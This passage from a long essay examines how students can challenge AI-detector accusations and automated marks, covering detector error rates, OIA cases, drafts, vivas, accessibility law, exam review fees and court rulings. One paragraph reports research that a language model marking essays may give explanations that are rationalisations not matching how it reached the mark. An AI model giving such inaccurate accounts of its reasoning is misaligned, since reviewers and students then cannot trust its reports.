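Evidence on disabled writers is thinner. Chambers and Kelley ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts and compared those from autism forums with those from general ones. It flagged 1.9% of the first group and 1.5% of the second, or 1.7% and 1.2% when they cut every post to exactly 300 words. They inferred who was autistic from the forum, and they used a detector that OpenAI had released in 2019 for a much older model. If the first pair of rates held for student essays, a flag would be nearly as strong evidence against an autistic student as against anyone else (82% against 86%, with π at 10% and *s* at 80%). But honest autistic students would be about a quarter more likely to face an accusation than other honest students.

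According to Chambers and Kelley, Turnitin, whose software many universities use, responded to the Liang study by reporting that its false positives differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts under its 300-word minimum. Aformeziem reports that Turnitin's chief product officer has also said that scores are probabilistic and should not be the only basis for a misconduct case. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) contrasts the high accuracy that makers report on benchmarks with the substantial errors that independent studies find. It also discusses "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to evade detectors, which mainly help people who set out to cheat.

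A student who relies on the 61% figure against a current commercial detector will probably lose the argument, and the evidence from admissions essays supports that outcome. She would do better to ask for the false positive rate of the product and setting her university used, on texts similar to hers in length and kind. If the university does not know that rate, the panel cannot decide how much weight the score deserves.

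Replacing the software with lecturers' judgement would not solve the problem. Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to judge which essays were AI-written. Given one AI-written and one human essay, staff would rate the AI-written one as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study relied on GPTZero's labels to determine which essays were AI-written, but more accurate labels probably wouldn't show that staff judgement is reliable enough to justify failing a student.

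### Why an explanation may not help

Suppose the university tells the student that her essay would have passed if its sentences had varied more in length. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. It may help with recourse, but it has no bearing on whether she wrote the essay.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove a general version of this point. A student may notice that an explanation conflicts with common sense, for example because two almost identical essays got opposite results. Even if her intuition is right, the conflict shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near her case. Nearly every model does, so the university has no reason to change this particular decision.

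They identify three kinds of evidence that should change it: wrong data about the student, new evidence the software never considered, such as drafts or handwritten notes, and disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a company could have trained ten equally good versions of its detector, differing only in arbitrary choices such as a random starting number, and four of them would have cleared her. Whichever answer is correct, at least four of the ten are wrong, so a version picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. Students often try something similar by pasting an essay into other detectors. This is weaker evidence because the argument requires equally good models, and detectors vary widely in quality.

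Huang and Grote add that many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, and an institution can choose to disclose only the harmless ones. A rejected applicant may hear that one more year of experience would have got her in, even though a different ethnicity would have too. They propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with a case worker to help choose them. They also distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. This distinction is useful in education, where an institution could reasonably require very little evidence before reviewing a decision.

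In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes a right for people to test a decision about them with changed inputs. They would have 30 days to request access to a test copy of the same version of the system, and could then run up to 50 queries. If a change that should not matter reversed the result, they would have grounds for an appeal, and the institution would have to justify the difference. If an AI detector flagged a student's essay, she could replace a few words with synonyms, or undo her grammar checker's corrections, and see whether the flag disappears. She could also test an essay she wrote before ChatGPT existed.

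Such tests can show that a flag is fragile or that the detector misreads her style, but not who wrote the essay. They could also teach people to evade the detector, which is one reason for the limit on queries. Stewart places education in a middle tier, where students would get limited access or have to go through a representative.

Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, 120 of them resolved. People who had obtained at least partial access to the evidence won 101 of 109 cases, or 93%, and people without access won 1 of 11. Among those with access, the success rate was much the same whether the organisation had explained its decision well, badly or not at all. As Stewart acknowledges, these figures are weak evidence that access caused the wins, because lawyers rarely bring cases they cannot prove and people with strong cases are more likely to obtain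 evidence. The cases also came from seven fields that did not include education. They are better evidence that a good explanation is not enough, because all four people who received detailed explanations but no access lost.

A language model's explanation of a mark may also be untrue. Williamson warns of this in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a January 2026 working paper for Ofqual, the exams regulator in England. The reasoning a model gives, she writes, may not match the process that produced the mark. She cites a caution from research on GPT-4 that its stated reasons may be rationalisations of marks that depended on irrelevant features of an essay. Without further tests, an exam board could not even rule out that a model had marked only the first half of an answer. Ofqual does not allow AI to be the sole marker in the qualifications it regulates. Where a school uses a language model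 for its own marking, the model's explanation, however fluent, is not evidence that the essay deserved its mark, so a reviewer has to compare the essay itself with the mark scheme.

### What the OIA's cases turned on

The OIA published five case summaries with its note, all under the title *AI and academic misconduct*. It found two complaints justified and one partly justified, and rejected another. The parties settled the fifth. The OIA describes the number of such complaints as low. The summaries show what an outside body looks for, but they cannot show how often universities get these cases wrong.

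In two of the cases the university had withheld evidence. An autistic student (case CS072501) denied using AI and submitted details of their planning and notes. The panel compared the essay with the student's other work, found misconduct and gave a mark of zero. The OIA accepted that the panel had considered the essay itself and had not relied only on the detector. But the student had never seen some of the comparison material, and the panel had not properly considered the planning evidence or given sufficient reasons. The student had also pointed out that the same software had flagged an earlier essay in which the university had agreed no AI was used. When the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct.

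An international student (CS072502) received no evidence before a viva (oral examination) about coursework that Turnitin had flagged. The university decided the case on the viva alone. It rejected the appeal because "the grounds had not been met", without responding meaningfully to the student's point that they had used the writing assistant Grammarly and believed this was allowed. The OIA recommended that the university offer to consider the case afresh.

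In another case, CS072504, the university had evidence but handled it badly. It said that an international student had admitted in a viva to translating and paraphrasing with AI. The OIA read the transcript and found that the student had described using Google to look up synonyms. The university had not asked for notes and drafts, although its own procedures required it to, and had not considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The complaint succeeded only in part, because the evidence supported the panel's separate finding that the student had colluded with another person.

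The postgraduate in CS072505 had a harder case, because the essay cited sources that did not exist. The student blamed poor record-keeping and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. Fake references are much better evidence of AI use than a detector's score, because anyone can check them, and the university was entitled to give them weight. But the OIA was concerned that the university had not explained why the student's evidence failed to persuade it. The university offered to reconsider, and the student accepted.

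In the complaint that failed, CS072503, a student said during a viva that they had used AI to help write their dissertation. They had not acknowledged this on the submission form, which asked for a declaration. The university considered the viva, the draft notes and the student's written and spoken responses. Its policy stated which uses were acceptable, and a previous misconduct case had drawn the student's attention to it. The student complained of getting no credit for honesty, but the OIA found the process fair and the mark of zero proportionate.

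In all five cases, the OIA examined whether the university had disclosed its evidence, considered the student's evidence and given reasons. It did not itself decide whether the student had used AI. A student who had used AI could therefore win a complaint because the university had handled the case carelessly, then lose when the university reconsidered it properly.

### Drafts, version history and oral examinations

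Drafts are usually the best evidence an honest student has. The OIA suggests that universities explicitly ask for notes and drafts, since students may not realise they matter. Version history, the record of changes that some word processors keep, can show an essay growing over several weeks. This evidence is not conclusive, because a student can copy out an AI-written essay by hand or ask a chatbot for a rough first draft.

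An invented example shows both the value and the danger of using drafts as evidence. Suppose that in the second row of the table, which has 800 correct flags and 450 false ones, 60% of the honest students and 10% of those who used AI can produce a convincing set of drafts. The students with drafts then include 270 honest ones and 80 AI users, so the chance that a flag is right falls from 64% to 23%. The students without drafts include 180 honest ones and 720 AI users, so for them the chance rises to 80%. The more weight panels give to drafts, the harder it is for honest students to clear themselves if they wrote by hand and threw the pages away, or worked in a program that saves only the latest version.

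Keeping records also burdens the student, who has to choose software that logs her changes, store the files and eventually let strangers read her false starts and private comments. File metadata, such as creation dates and editing times, can mislead. An essay pasted into a clean document just before the deadline may appear to have been written in four minutes. The OIA therefore advises universities to explain what they think the metadata shows and let the student respond.

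A viva can test whether a student understands her submission, but this is imperfect evidence that she wrote it. She may have studied an essay that AI wrote for her, or forgotten one she wrote herself. The OIA advises examiners to allow for the time since she wrote it, and to ask how she worked as well as what she knows. In case CS072502, the university asked only about the subject, after what the student described as a significant delay.

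Vivas also disadvantage some honest students. Someone who writes good English slowly may speak it badly under pressure. The autistic student in CS072501, who had anxiety and depression and had recently been bereaved, could not attend the disciplinary panel. A fair procedure would let such a student answer questions in writing or bring a supporter. The main burden on universities is staff time. Aformeziem, who favours oral defences and staged submission of work, concedes that every credible alternative to the take-home essay costs more per student, and that this is why universities turned to detectors.

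Universities could reduce the burden on honest students by telling them, when they set the work, which records to keep and for how long. If a university gave no such instruction, its panel should not treat missing drafts as a sign of guilt.

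## Making an appeal easy to find, file and pursue

A student with good evidence may still not appeal, because appealing takes time, nerve and sometimes money. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, divide the burdens of dealing with the state into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a service exists, whether you qualify and how to get it. Compliance costs come from completing forms, supplying documents and answering officials' demands. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and a sense of lost control.

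A student first has to learn that she can appeal at all, then find the form, the deadline and the reasons that the institution accepts. To comply, she has to fill in the form, write drafts and perhaps pay a fee. The psychological burden is probably worst in misconduct cases, because she has to show her private notes to an institution that has just called her a cheat. Wonkhe's *Students don’t think anything will change. They’re probably right* reports a survey in which 35% of students cited a lack of time or energy as a barrier to making complaints, and about a quarter worried that complaining might affect their grades or their relationships with staff. Students who feel that they don't belong at university are also unlikely to challenge a mark. According to Times Higher Education's *Bureaucracy in higher education isn’t just inefficient, it’s unfair*, students who are the first in their family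 to attend university sometimes take their confusion over enrolment forms as a sign that they don't belong there.

Moynihan and colleagues warn that burdens which look minor to an administrator can have large effects, partly because people favour the status quo and avoid effort that brings benefits only later. After an automated decision, the status quo is the software's result, which a student accepts by doing nothing. The wording of a notice can help. In an experiment on an American tax credit, simple reminders that stated the potential gain worked better than complicated ones or ones that left out the benefit. A university could state near the top of its decision letter that an appeal can change the result, link to the form there, and leave the regulations for later.

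### One university's appeal, step by step

Rutgers, a public university in New Jersey, has one appeal procedure for all academic misconduct. Suppose a lecturer there fails a student after relying on an AI detector. Rutgers' *Academic Integrity Appeal Process* gives the student ten working days to submit a form and any supporting documents. She must argue that the facts do not support the decision, that a procedural error substantially affected it, that the sanction is grossly disproportionate, or that important new information has emerged. A committee decides on the written record without meeting her.

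Rutgers mentions no fee and gives no figures for students' time. The hours in this table are rough estimates for a student who has kept her drafts.

| Step | What the student does | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the rules | Finds the form and works out which of the four grounds fits | 1–2 |
| Getting advice | Finds an adviser and explains the case | 1–2 |
| Collecting evidence | Exports the version history, finds notes, obtains the detector's report | 2–5 |
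| Writing and filing | Completes the form and a statement by the deadline | 3–6 |
| Waiting | Nothing, while the committee reads the file and the other side's responses | 0 |
| Total | One form, several documents, one deadline, no stated fee | 7–15 |

The detector's flag took none of her time, because she was handing in the essay anyway, so even seven hours is a lot by the White House's convenience test. The university might save her two or three hours by sending the detector's report with its decision, filling in her details on the form and explaining each ground for appeal with an example, though she would still have to find her own drafts.

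A student without an adviser could easily choose the wrong ground for appeal. New information must have been "previously unavailable or unknown" at the time of the first decision, so drafts that were on her laptop all along may not qualify. She would do better to argue that the facts do not support the decision.

Rutgers makes waiting for an appeal decision less harmful to the student. It imposes no sanction until she has exhausted her appeals, and it gives her a temporary grade if a final one is due before then. If the committee confirms a suspension, an expulsion or an XF grade, a senior officer decides the final sanction, apparently without requiring a second form.

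A Scottish school student who disputes an exam grade has much less to do. SQA's *Your Results 2025* (2025), a booklet from Scotland's exam authority at the time, lists what she must provide: her name, email address, date of birth and candidate number. Providing these might take ten minutes, since the exam board already has her answers.

### Forms that disabled students can use

The main technical standard for accessible websites is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium. Version 2.2 dates from October 2023. Its requirements have three levels, A, AA and AAA, and laws usually require the first two.

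Under Timing Adjustable (level A), a user must be able to turn off a time limit or extend it to at least ten times its original length. Alternatively, the site can warn the user before time runs out and allow at least 20 seconds to extend the limit with a simple action, such as pressing the space bar. This helps a student who dictates her statement and needs an hour for a form that logs people out after 20 minutes. But the criterion exempts limits longer than 20 hours, so it doesn't cover a ten-day appeal deadline, and she has to ask the university for more days.

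Redundant Entry (level A), new in version 2.2, covers forms that make people type the same thing twice. If a student has already given her candidate number, a later page in the same process must fill it in or let her select it, unless there is a good reason not to, such as security. The criterion does not require a university to copy details from its other systems, though doing so would also save students some typing.

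Under Accessible Authentication (level AA), also new, a site may not make users remember a password, copy out a code or solve a puzzle to log in unless it offers another method or allows help, such as a password manager. Narrow exceptions allow tests that ask users to recognise objects, or to identify pictures they supplied. Other criteria require forms to use text to identify mistakes, and to suggest corrections where possible.

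The documents need checking as well as the form. If a detector's report marks suspect passages only in colour, it fails another level A criterion, and a blind student cannot tell which sentences she has to defend. If the report is a scanned image, her screen reader cannot read it.

Ordinary technical faults can also stop people from filing an appeal. SQA's *Registering a National Qualifications appeal*, which accompanied Scotland's 2021 form, warned MacBook users of a problem entering their date of birth in Safari. It told them to try Chrome and, if that failed, a different device. A student whose only computer has specially adapted software may not have another device to use.

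### Phone calls, translation and hearings

Some students cannot use even a well-designed website. The White House describes an unemployment benefits system in Colorado that required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone. No human alternative was readily available, and many people could not get benefits as a result. A university that sends login codes only to a phone app risks shutting students out of appeals in the same way. For appealing by phone call to be a real alternative, the call itself should count as filing the appeal. Staff would write down what the student says, read it back and send her a copy. An appeal sent by post should count as filed on the day it was posted.

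WCAG has a criterion on reading level, but only at level AAA, so a form that meets level AA can still be hard to understand. A form could replace "grossly disproportionate" with "much too harsh for what you did". Universities should have someone check translations of their standard letters, because a student could lose her chance to appeal if a deadline is mistranslated. If a student writes her statement in her first language and translates it with software, the result may look AI-written, and a panel that already suspects her may count this against her. The university should therefore state that it allows translation tools in appeals and will not use the style of the statement as evidence.

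At a hearing, a deaf student may need an interpreter or live captions. An autistic student may need the questions in advance, and someone with chronic pain may need breaks or a video call. The appeal form should include a question about such needs. If the university's disability office already holds the medical evidence, students should not have to supply it again or explain their condition to the panel. Rutgers's written procedure spares students a hearing but disadvantages those who explain themselves better in speech.

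The White House also wanted institutions to test whether disabled users can request adjustments. A university can do this by giving several disabled students a sample decision letter and asking them to appeal using their own equipment. It can record how long each student takes, where they get stuck and who gives up, then repeat the test whenever the form changes. Automated accessibility checkers can find missing labels but not confusing instructions.

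### Disability-access law

In April 2024 the US Department of Justice adopted a rule under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) that requires state and local public bodies to make their web content and mobile apps meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA. Campus Technology's *DOJ Extends Deadline for ADA Title II Compliance* (2026) lists student portals and online forms among the content covered, so the rule applies to a public university's appeal form. The rule also covers content provided through contractors, so it still applies if a company runs the portal for the university.

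The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026), an interim rule issued in April, delayed the compliance dates by about a year. Public bodies with a population of 50,000 or more now have until 26 April 2027, and smaller bodies and special districts have until 26 April 2028. "Population" means residents, not enrolled students, and a state university uses the population of its state.

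The department postponed the dates after associations of schools and universities complained about costs and staffing. Accessibility groups objected that many colleges had already taken meaningful steps to comply and that delay would harm disabled students. The department accepts that the extension may mean a disabled person has to request an accessible version of a document and wait for it. That wait is a serious problem for a blind student with ten working days to appeal, so a fair university would start her deadline on the day she receives a version she can read. The ADA's general ban on disability discrimination applies in the meantime.

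Version 2.1 includes Timing Adjustable but not Redundant Entry or Accessible Authentication, so the American rule will not require those two even in 2027. Private colleges come under a different part of the ADA, which has no equivalent web rule. Those that take federal money must also comply with Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act.

In the UK, accessibility regulations from 2018 apply to most universities' websites, and the government tests against WCAG 2.2 at level AA. Schools are partly exempt, but the regulations still cover content that people need to use their services, which arguably includes an appeal form. The Equality Act 2010 also requires schools and universities to make reasonable adjustments for disabled students, such as a later deadline or a different kind of hearing. The EU's Web Accessibility Directive relies on a technical standard whose 2021 edition uses WCAG 2.1. Member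 states may exempt schools, but not their essential online administrative functions.

### Whether the student can file

School exams in England and Scotland offer a useful comparison, although the reviews mainly concern human marking. In England, a student who doubts her GCSE or A-level result usually cannot ask the exam board to review it. Ofqual's *Review of marking for GCSE, AS and A Level results* (2026) states that only schools and colleges can do so, with the student's written consent. Private candidates, who registered for the exam individually, can ask for a review themselves, so exam boards can evidently handle requests from individuals.

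If the school refuses to request a review, it must let the student appeal against the refusal, according to the government guidance *What to do if you think there is a mistake* (2026). But the student may not have time. *Post-results services* (2026), a guide from AQA, England's largest exam board, gives 13 August 2026 as A-level results day and 20 August as the deadline for priority reviews, the faster service for students whose university place depends on the result. A dispute with the school over whether to request a review could take up that whole week. The school can also stop the student later. One question to settle before a further appeal, according to JCQ's flowchart for students, *Post-Results Services, Summer 2026* (2026), is whether the school agrees that there may have been an error.

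One reason to involve the school is that teachers know the mark scheme and can notice when a whole class has lost marks on the same question. But a student then depends on her teachers' time, budget and judgement.

Scottish students have been able to appeal directly since 2023, and they can do so free of charge under SQA's *Appeals Service for National 5, Higher and Advanced Higher Courses* (2025). *Answers to your questions about results day* (2026), from SQA's successor, Qualifications Scotland, gave students three weeks to appeal from results day on 4 August, and schools three days longer. Schools must still approve priority appeals and pass on the outcome. The outcome is final, whereas a school in England can make a formal appeal and then ask Ofqual to check whether the exam board followed its procedures. Direct filing seems more valuable than these extra stages, because a student whose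 school won't request a review never reaches them.

### Fees and refunds

English exam boards charge for a review of marking only if the grade stays the same. *Post-Results Services* (2026), a list of charges for that summer's GCSEs, gives AQA's fee as £44.85 and OCR's, the highest of the four boards listed, as £67.75. The fee is per paper and is not refunded if the mark rises but the grade does not, according to a school's notice, *Post Results Fees*. Reviewing both papers of a two-paper GCSE therefore costs between £89.70 and £135.50 if the grade stays the same. Appealing after the review is much more expensive. For exams in November 2026 and January 2027, AQA's *Entry fees and other charges for the UK and International Centres* (2026) lists £133.20 for the first stage of an appeal and £228.20 for the second.

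Texas districts owe $50 for each rescore that brings no improvement. About 51,000 of the reading requests in spring 2026 brought none, which would cost districts about $2.6 million at the full rate. In a Dallas Morning News story republished by the News-Journal, a Dallas principal said that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, were unlikely to risk $50 on a second opinion, and that he was glad the district took the risk for them. Even the small Alpine district owed about $2,500 after sending 79 tests for rescoring, of which roughly 37% improved. Whether a child gets a rescore can depend on how willing the district's superintendent is to risk the fee.

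A fee can deter poorer families from appealing even if it is refunded when they win. Let *p* be the chance of success, *B* the value of success to the family in dollars, and *F* the fee if they lose. The appeal is worth making if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F* / (*B* + *F*). If *B* is $450 and *F* is $50, the family should appeal if its chance is better than 10%. Suppose a poorer family values success just as much, but losing $50 hurts them as much as losing $250 would hurt the first family. They would need a chance above about 36%, so the fee would deter them from an appeal with a one-in-three chance of success, even though the richer family would appeal with a one-in-eight chance.

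### Free advisers

Moynihan and colleagues cite two experiments on helping students with paperwork. In one, help completing applications for federal student aid dramatically increased both applications and college enrolment. In the other, researchers sent students a list of suitable colleges, the net cost of each and a voucher for free applications. Low-income students who received the package were 46% more likely to attend a selective college than those who did not. Both experiments suggest that practical help can change what students do, although neither concerned appeals, where the student also has an opponent.

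The White House gives the example of healthcare "navigators", who help people apply for insurance. For 2022 the federal government increased funding so that organisations could train more than 1,500 of them. An appeals adviser could explain the grounds for appeal, check the evidence and attend the hearing. The adviser should not work for the office that brings misconduct charges, and should tell students when they have no case. Qualifications Scotland wants schools, where possible, to talk to students who are appealing and make sure they understand that a grade can go down.

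### Do easy appeals invite weak claims?

If appealing takes no money or effort, more people with weak cases will appeal, and reviewers will have less time for the strong ones. Moynihan and colleagues accept that burdens often serve legitimate purposes. Qualifications Scotland warns that its October decisions may come later if it receives many appeals, which would also delay students with strong cases.

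The Texas figures partly support this objection. Of the roughly 43,000 additional reading requests in 2026, about one in six succeeded, compared with nearly three in ten of the requests in 2025. The comparison is rough because the 2025 count was incomplete and automatic rescoring has since removed some of the most promising cases. The additional requests were probably weaker on average, but thousands of them succeeded.

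Universities could keep the first request short, as in Scotland. In a misconduct case, a two-line message could be enough to meet the deadline, with the documents due a week or two later. Students who continued would still have to prepare the documents, and the university would receive more requests. But some students would drop their appeals after seeing the evidence, and those appeals would take little of a reviewer's time.

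Another is a quick check for obvious errors. English exam boards offer one, which confirms that examiners marked every question and added up and recorded the marks correctly. AQA charges £9.70 for it, and results typically take up to 10 days, half the time of a standard review. For an AI accusation, an administrator could check that the report belongs to the right essay, that the text is long enough for the software and that the score passes the university's threshold. The appeal should not end if the check finds no errors, because the check doesn't review anyone's judgement.

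Students can also filter out weak claims themselves if they see the evidence first. AQA provides free copies of marked papers for this purpose. But a copy can take up to a week to arrive, so AQA advises students with a university place at stake to request a priority review straight away, without seeing their papers first.

The hardest question is whether an appeal should be able to lower a student's grade. A review of marking can do so in England or Scotland, but a rescore in Texas cannot lower a score. Holyrood's *Student grades could move up or down under appeals process* reports a 2021 dispute over this in Scotland. The children's commissioner had called for a "no detriment" process, but the education secretary argued that grades must reflect actual attainment, so reviewers had to be free to lower them.

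The education secretary's argument has some merit, because two competent markers often differ by a mark or so, and if a review can only raise marks, students who ask for one gain from chance disagreements. But allowing marks to fall only on appeal does not make marking accurate either, because students with over-generous marks can keep them by not appealing. The risk of a lower mark also deters cautious students whose marks are too low. In misconduct cases, a student's appeal should never lead to a heavier sanction, because the fear of one would stop innocent students from appealing. Rutgers allows its committee to "modify" a sanction but does not specify in which direction.

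Institutions can also look for errors without waiting for appeals. Texas, for example, automatically rescores near misses, and this will be free to school districts under the state's new tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that in a separate annual check, experts reviewed brief typed answers for ones that deserved credit but did not fit the scoring rules, such as "ferst" for "first". About 27,200 students gained credit without having to ask, and none lost any. That is roughly twice the number of scores that rose after districts' requests that spring. The automated scoring engine had not marked these answers, so the result is not evidence about its accuracy.

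## The reviewer's independence, powers and scope

A timely appeal with good evidence can still fail if the reviewer made the original decision or lacks the power to change it. Two students accused of using AI took their American universities to court. The student who challenged a compulsory workshop won, while the student who challenged an expulsion lost, largely because the second university had held a much fuller hearing.

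### Newby v. Adelphi University

Orion Newby, who is autistic, entered Adelphi University, a private university in New York State, in August 2024 and joined its Bridges Program, which supports autistic students. In November he submitted an essay for a world civilisation course, after getting help from a Bridges tutor. Turnitin's detector gave the essay an AI score of 100%. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it zero and on 20 November reported Newby to the university's academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe. Oelze wrote that Newby denied using AI but admitted using Grammarly. In his court petition, Newby stated that he had denied using Grammarly to write the essay.

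Newby sent Lacombe written objections the same day. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's own and ZeroGPT, and he reported that both gave a 0% chance of AI writing. On 3 December Lacombe notified him that Oelze had found him responsible. Newby could appeal only to Lacombe, and the university would block his registration for courses unless he attended a plagiarism workshop within 30 days.

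The notice surprised even the professor, Oelze. He emailed Newby the next day that he had expected Lacombe's team to consider the file and make its own decision on his accusation. Instead, he wrote, the system seemed to treat a student as responsible by default "unless you contest the claim again".

Newby appealed on 5 December, complaining that he had received neither an impartial hearing nor an adviser of his choice. Lacombe rejected the appeal two days later. He wrote that a "group of faculty" had reviewed the report and concluded that Oelze's evidence and reasoning met the university's standards.

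In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), the Supreme Court, Nassau County, which is a trial court despite its name, annulled both the finding and the rejection of the appeal. New York courts do not rehear a private university's disciplinary cases. They consider only whether the university acted arbitrarily and whether it substantially followed its own rules. The judge, Randy Sue Marber, gave four reasons for ruling against Adelphi:

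- Oelze's email undermined the accusation, and both of Lacombe's decisions depended on that accusation.
- Adelphi's Code of Conduct promised students an adviser of their choice, and Newby had none. Adelphi argued that only its separate Code of Academic Integrity applied, but Marber found nothing in the Code of Conduct that exempted such cases.
- Lacombe had not considered the results from the other two detectors, although the Code of Conduct required a meaningful opportunity to be heard.
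- Lacombe had issued the decision and also decided the appeal, which made the promised right of appeal meaningless.

Marber ordered Adelphi to remove the violation from Newby's record and cancelled the sanction. Newby had also asked for his tuition fees and costs, which Marber apparently denied, because she denied every request she had not specifically addressed. Her order does not mention the essay's mark of zero.

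Marber did not find that Newby had not used AI, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court had. She also did not rule on whether AI detectors work. She criticised Lacombe for ignoring the other two results, but a reviewer who considered them could reasonably have given them little weight. Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a law firm's guide, treats the case as a warning against relying too heavily on detectors, and advises universities to treat a flag as a reason to follow up with the student. The advice is sound, but Adelphi could have lost on the same grounds even if the detector had been perfect.

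Marber's first reason seems the weakest. Oelze's email was mainly about procedure, and he did not withdraw the accusation, although his suggestion that Newby deny it again may mean he had some doubt. Marber's objection to Lacombe's two roles is easier to apply elsewhere. *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student*, a note by the Californian law firm LCW, concludes that someone uninvolved in the original decision should decide the appeal. But other courts do not have to follow a trial court's ruling, and this one depended on Adelphi having promised an appeal.

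### The University of Minnesota expulsion

Haishan Yang was in the third year of a health economics doctorate at the University of Minnesota, a public university. On 5 August 2024 he took an exam whose instructions banned AI tools. The four academics who graded it became suspicious. According to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), they compared his answers with ChatGPT's and found near-identical examples and phrasing, including several exact matches. They also thought the answers were unlike his earlier writing.

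Yang sent the university a 35-page defence and chose a formal hearing over an informal settlement that would also have meant expulsion. Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that an advocate represented him, and that both sides presented exhibits and cross-examined witnesses. The Minnesota Office of Administrative Hearings' *Order of Dismissal* (2025), from a related case, records that the panel voted 5–0 against him and expelled him. He appealed to the provost's office, where a vice provost upheld the expulsion in January 2025.

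The university had submitted an AI-probability score as evidence despite Yang's objection, but the panel did not rely on AI-detection evidence, so this was not really an automated decision. The panel trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing. It also cited Yang's irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistent testimony.

A federal judge dismissed Yang's lawsuit in October 2025, finding that he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a full opportunity to present evidence, and an appeal. The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion on 2 February 2026. Yang had complained that he received a link to some of the AI-generated evidence only at the end of the hearing, but the court answered that he had known about the AI evidence and the charges for months. It held that substantial evidence supported the panel's decision, a standard that is met if a reasonable panel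 could have reached the same conclusion, even if the judges themselves would not have.

The graders' claim to recognise AI writing deserves some caution, because the admissions staff whom Isley and colleagues tested were only moderately better than chance at it. The exact matches with ChatGPT are better evidence, since other people can check them. Yang's advocate tried to run a similar check during the hearing by generating new ChatGPT answers, but the chair stopped him, saying that the committee "does not create new evidence". Because a chatbot's answers vary between attempts, more answers could have shown how typical the matching passages were. The chair also had a good reason to refuse, because the other side cannot prepare a reply to a live demonstration. A panel could avoid the problem by having both sides exchange such tests before the hearing.

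Universities give students a fuller process when they face expulsion than when they only have to attend a workshop. But CBS News reported that a second alleged offence could have led to Newby's expulsion. A university that decides first offences carelessly may later expel a student partly because of a finding that nobody examined properly.

### Separating the appeal from the first decision

Yang's graders accused him, a panel decided the case and a vice provost heard the appeal. At Adelphi, the "group of faculty" might have provided some separation, but the judgment does not identify its members, and Marber treated Lacombe as the decision-maker at both stages. A university can prevent this doubt by telling the student who reviewed the appeal, what the reviewers read and whether they were involved in the case earlier.

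A different person is not always independent enough. A junior lecturer may be reluctant to overrule the head of department who will decide on her promotion, and a colleague who advised on the original accusation has already taken a side. If the case began with software, the reviewer also needs some independence from that software. A reviewer who runs the essay through the same detector will probably get much the same score, and so learn almost nothing about whether the first score was right.

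The reviewer also needs the power to act on her conclusion. If she thinks an accusation was wrong, she should be able to cancel the penalty, restore the mark and clear the record. A reviewer who can only send the case back leaves the final decision with the person who may have made the mistake. Sending it back makes sense when evidence is missing or the hearing was incomplete, provided someone else takes over.

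### Procedure, errors or a fresh decision

A reviewer's instructions can limit her to one of three kinds of review. In a procedural check, she considers whether the institution followed its own rules, and leaves the result alone if it did. In a search for errors, she examines the decision itself but changes it only if she finds a mistake. In a fresh decision, she weighs the evidence and decides the case as though for the first time.

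Adelphi's faculty group seems to have searched for errors. Its members concluded that Oelze's evidence was good enough, which is different from deciding for themselves whether Newby had used AI. To make a fresh decision, they would have had to weigh Turnitin's score of 100% against the two scores of 0% and Newby's account. They would also have had good reason to speak to the tutor who helped him with the essay.

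Since 2016, Ofqual's rules for GCSEs and A-levels in England have allowed reviewers to change a mark only to correct a marking error. Errors include adding up the marks wrongly, failing to apply the mark scheme, and giving a mark that no examiner could reasonably have given. A reasonable mark stands even if the reviewer would have given a different one.

Suppose competent examiners could reasonably give an essay anything from 12 to 15 marks out of 20. The student needs 14 for her grade, and the reviewer thinks the essay deserves 14.

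| What the first examiner did | First mark | After a procedural check | After a search for errors | After a fresh decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the last page | 8 | Goes back for full marking | 14 | 14 |
| Read everything but marked far too harshly | 9 | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| Marked at the low end of the reasonable range | 12 | 12 | 12 | 14 |

A reviewer who checks only procedure will miss the case in the second row, where a harsh examiner followed every step but got the mark badly wrong. Searching for errors would catch that case, but the student in the third row still wouldn't get the grade the reviewer thinks she earned.

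An exam board can reasonably argue for leaving her at 12. The reviewer's 14 is another opinion within the acceptable range, and a different reviewer might have given 13. If the two examiners are equally skilled and make independent errors, replacing one mark with the other does not make marking more accurate on average. Averaging the two marks would, but a review does not do that. A fresh decision would also give students who ask for a review a second chance that equally good students with the same mark did not get. Ofqual adopted the narrow rule partly to avoid this unfairness.

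Students who ask for reviews are not a random sample, which weakens the argument about accuracy. If a student's teachers expected 15 and she got 12, her examiner is more likely to have been harsh than generous. The second examiner is no more likely to be harsh than generous, so for students like her a fresh mark will usually be closer than the first to what the work deserves, though fresh marking is still unfair to students who do not ask for it.

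The English rule makes sense because an examiner has already read the answer and formed a reasonable opinion of it. If software gave the 12 and nobody read the essay, there is no such opinion to respect. A reviewer who may only correct errors would still have to leave the 12 in place, and the student would never learn what mark a person would have given her. The first review of a fully automated mark should therefore be a fresh decision, ideally by someone who has not seen the software's mark. Later reviews can reasonably be narrower. Ofqual does not allow AI to be the sole marker in these exams, so the problem is more likely to arise in universities.

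### The academic judgement bar

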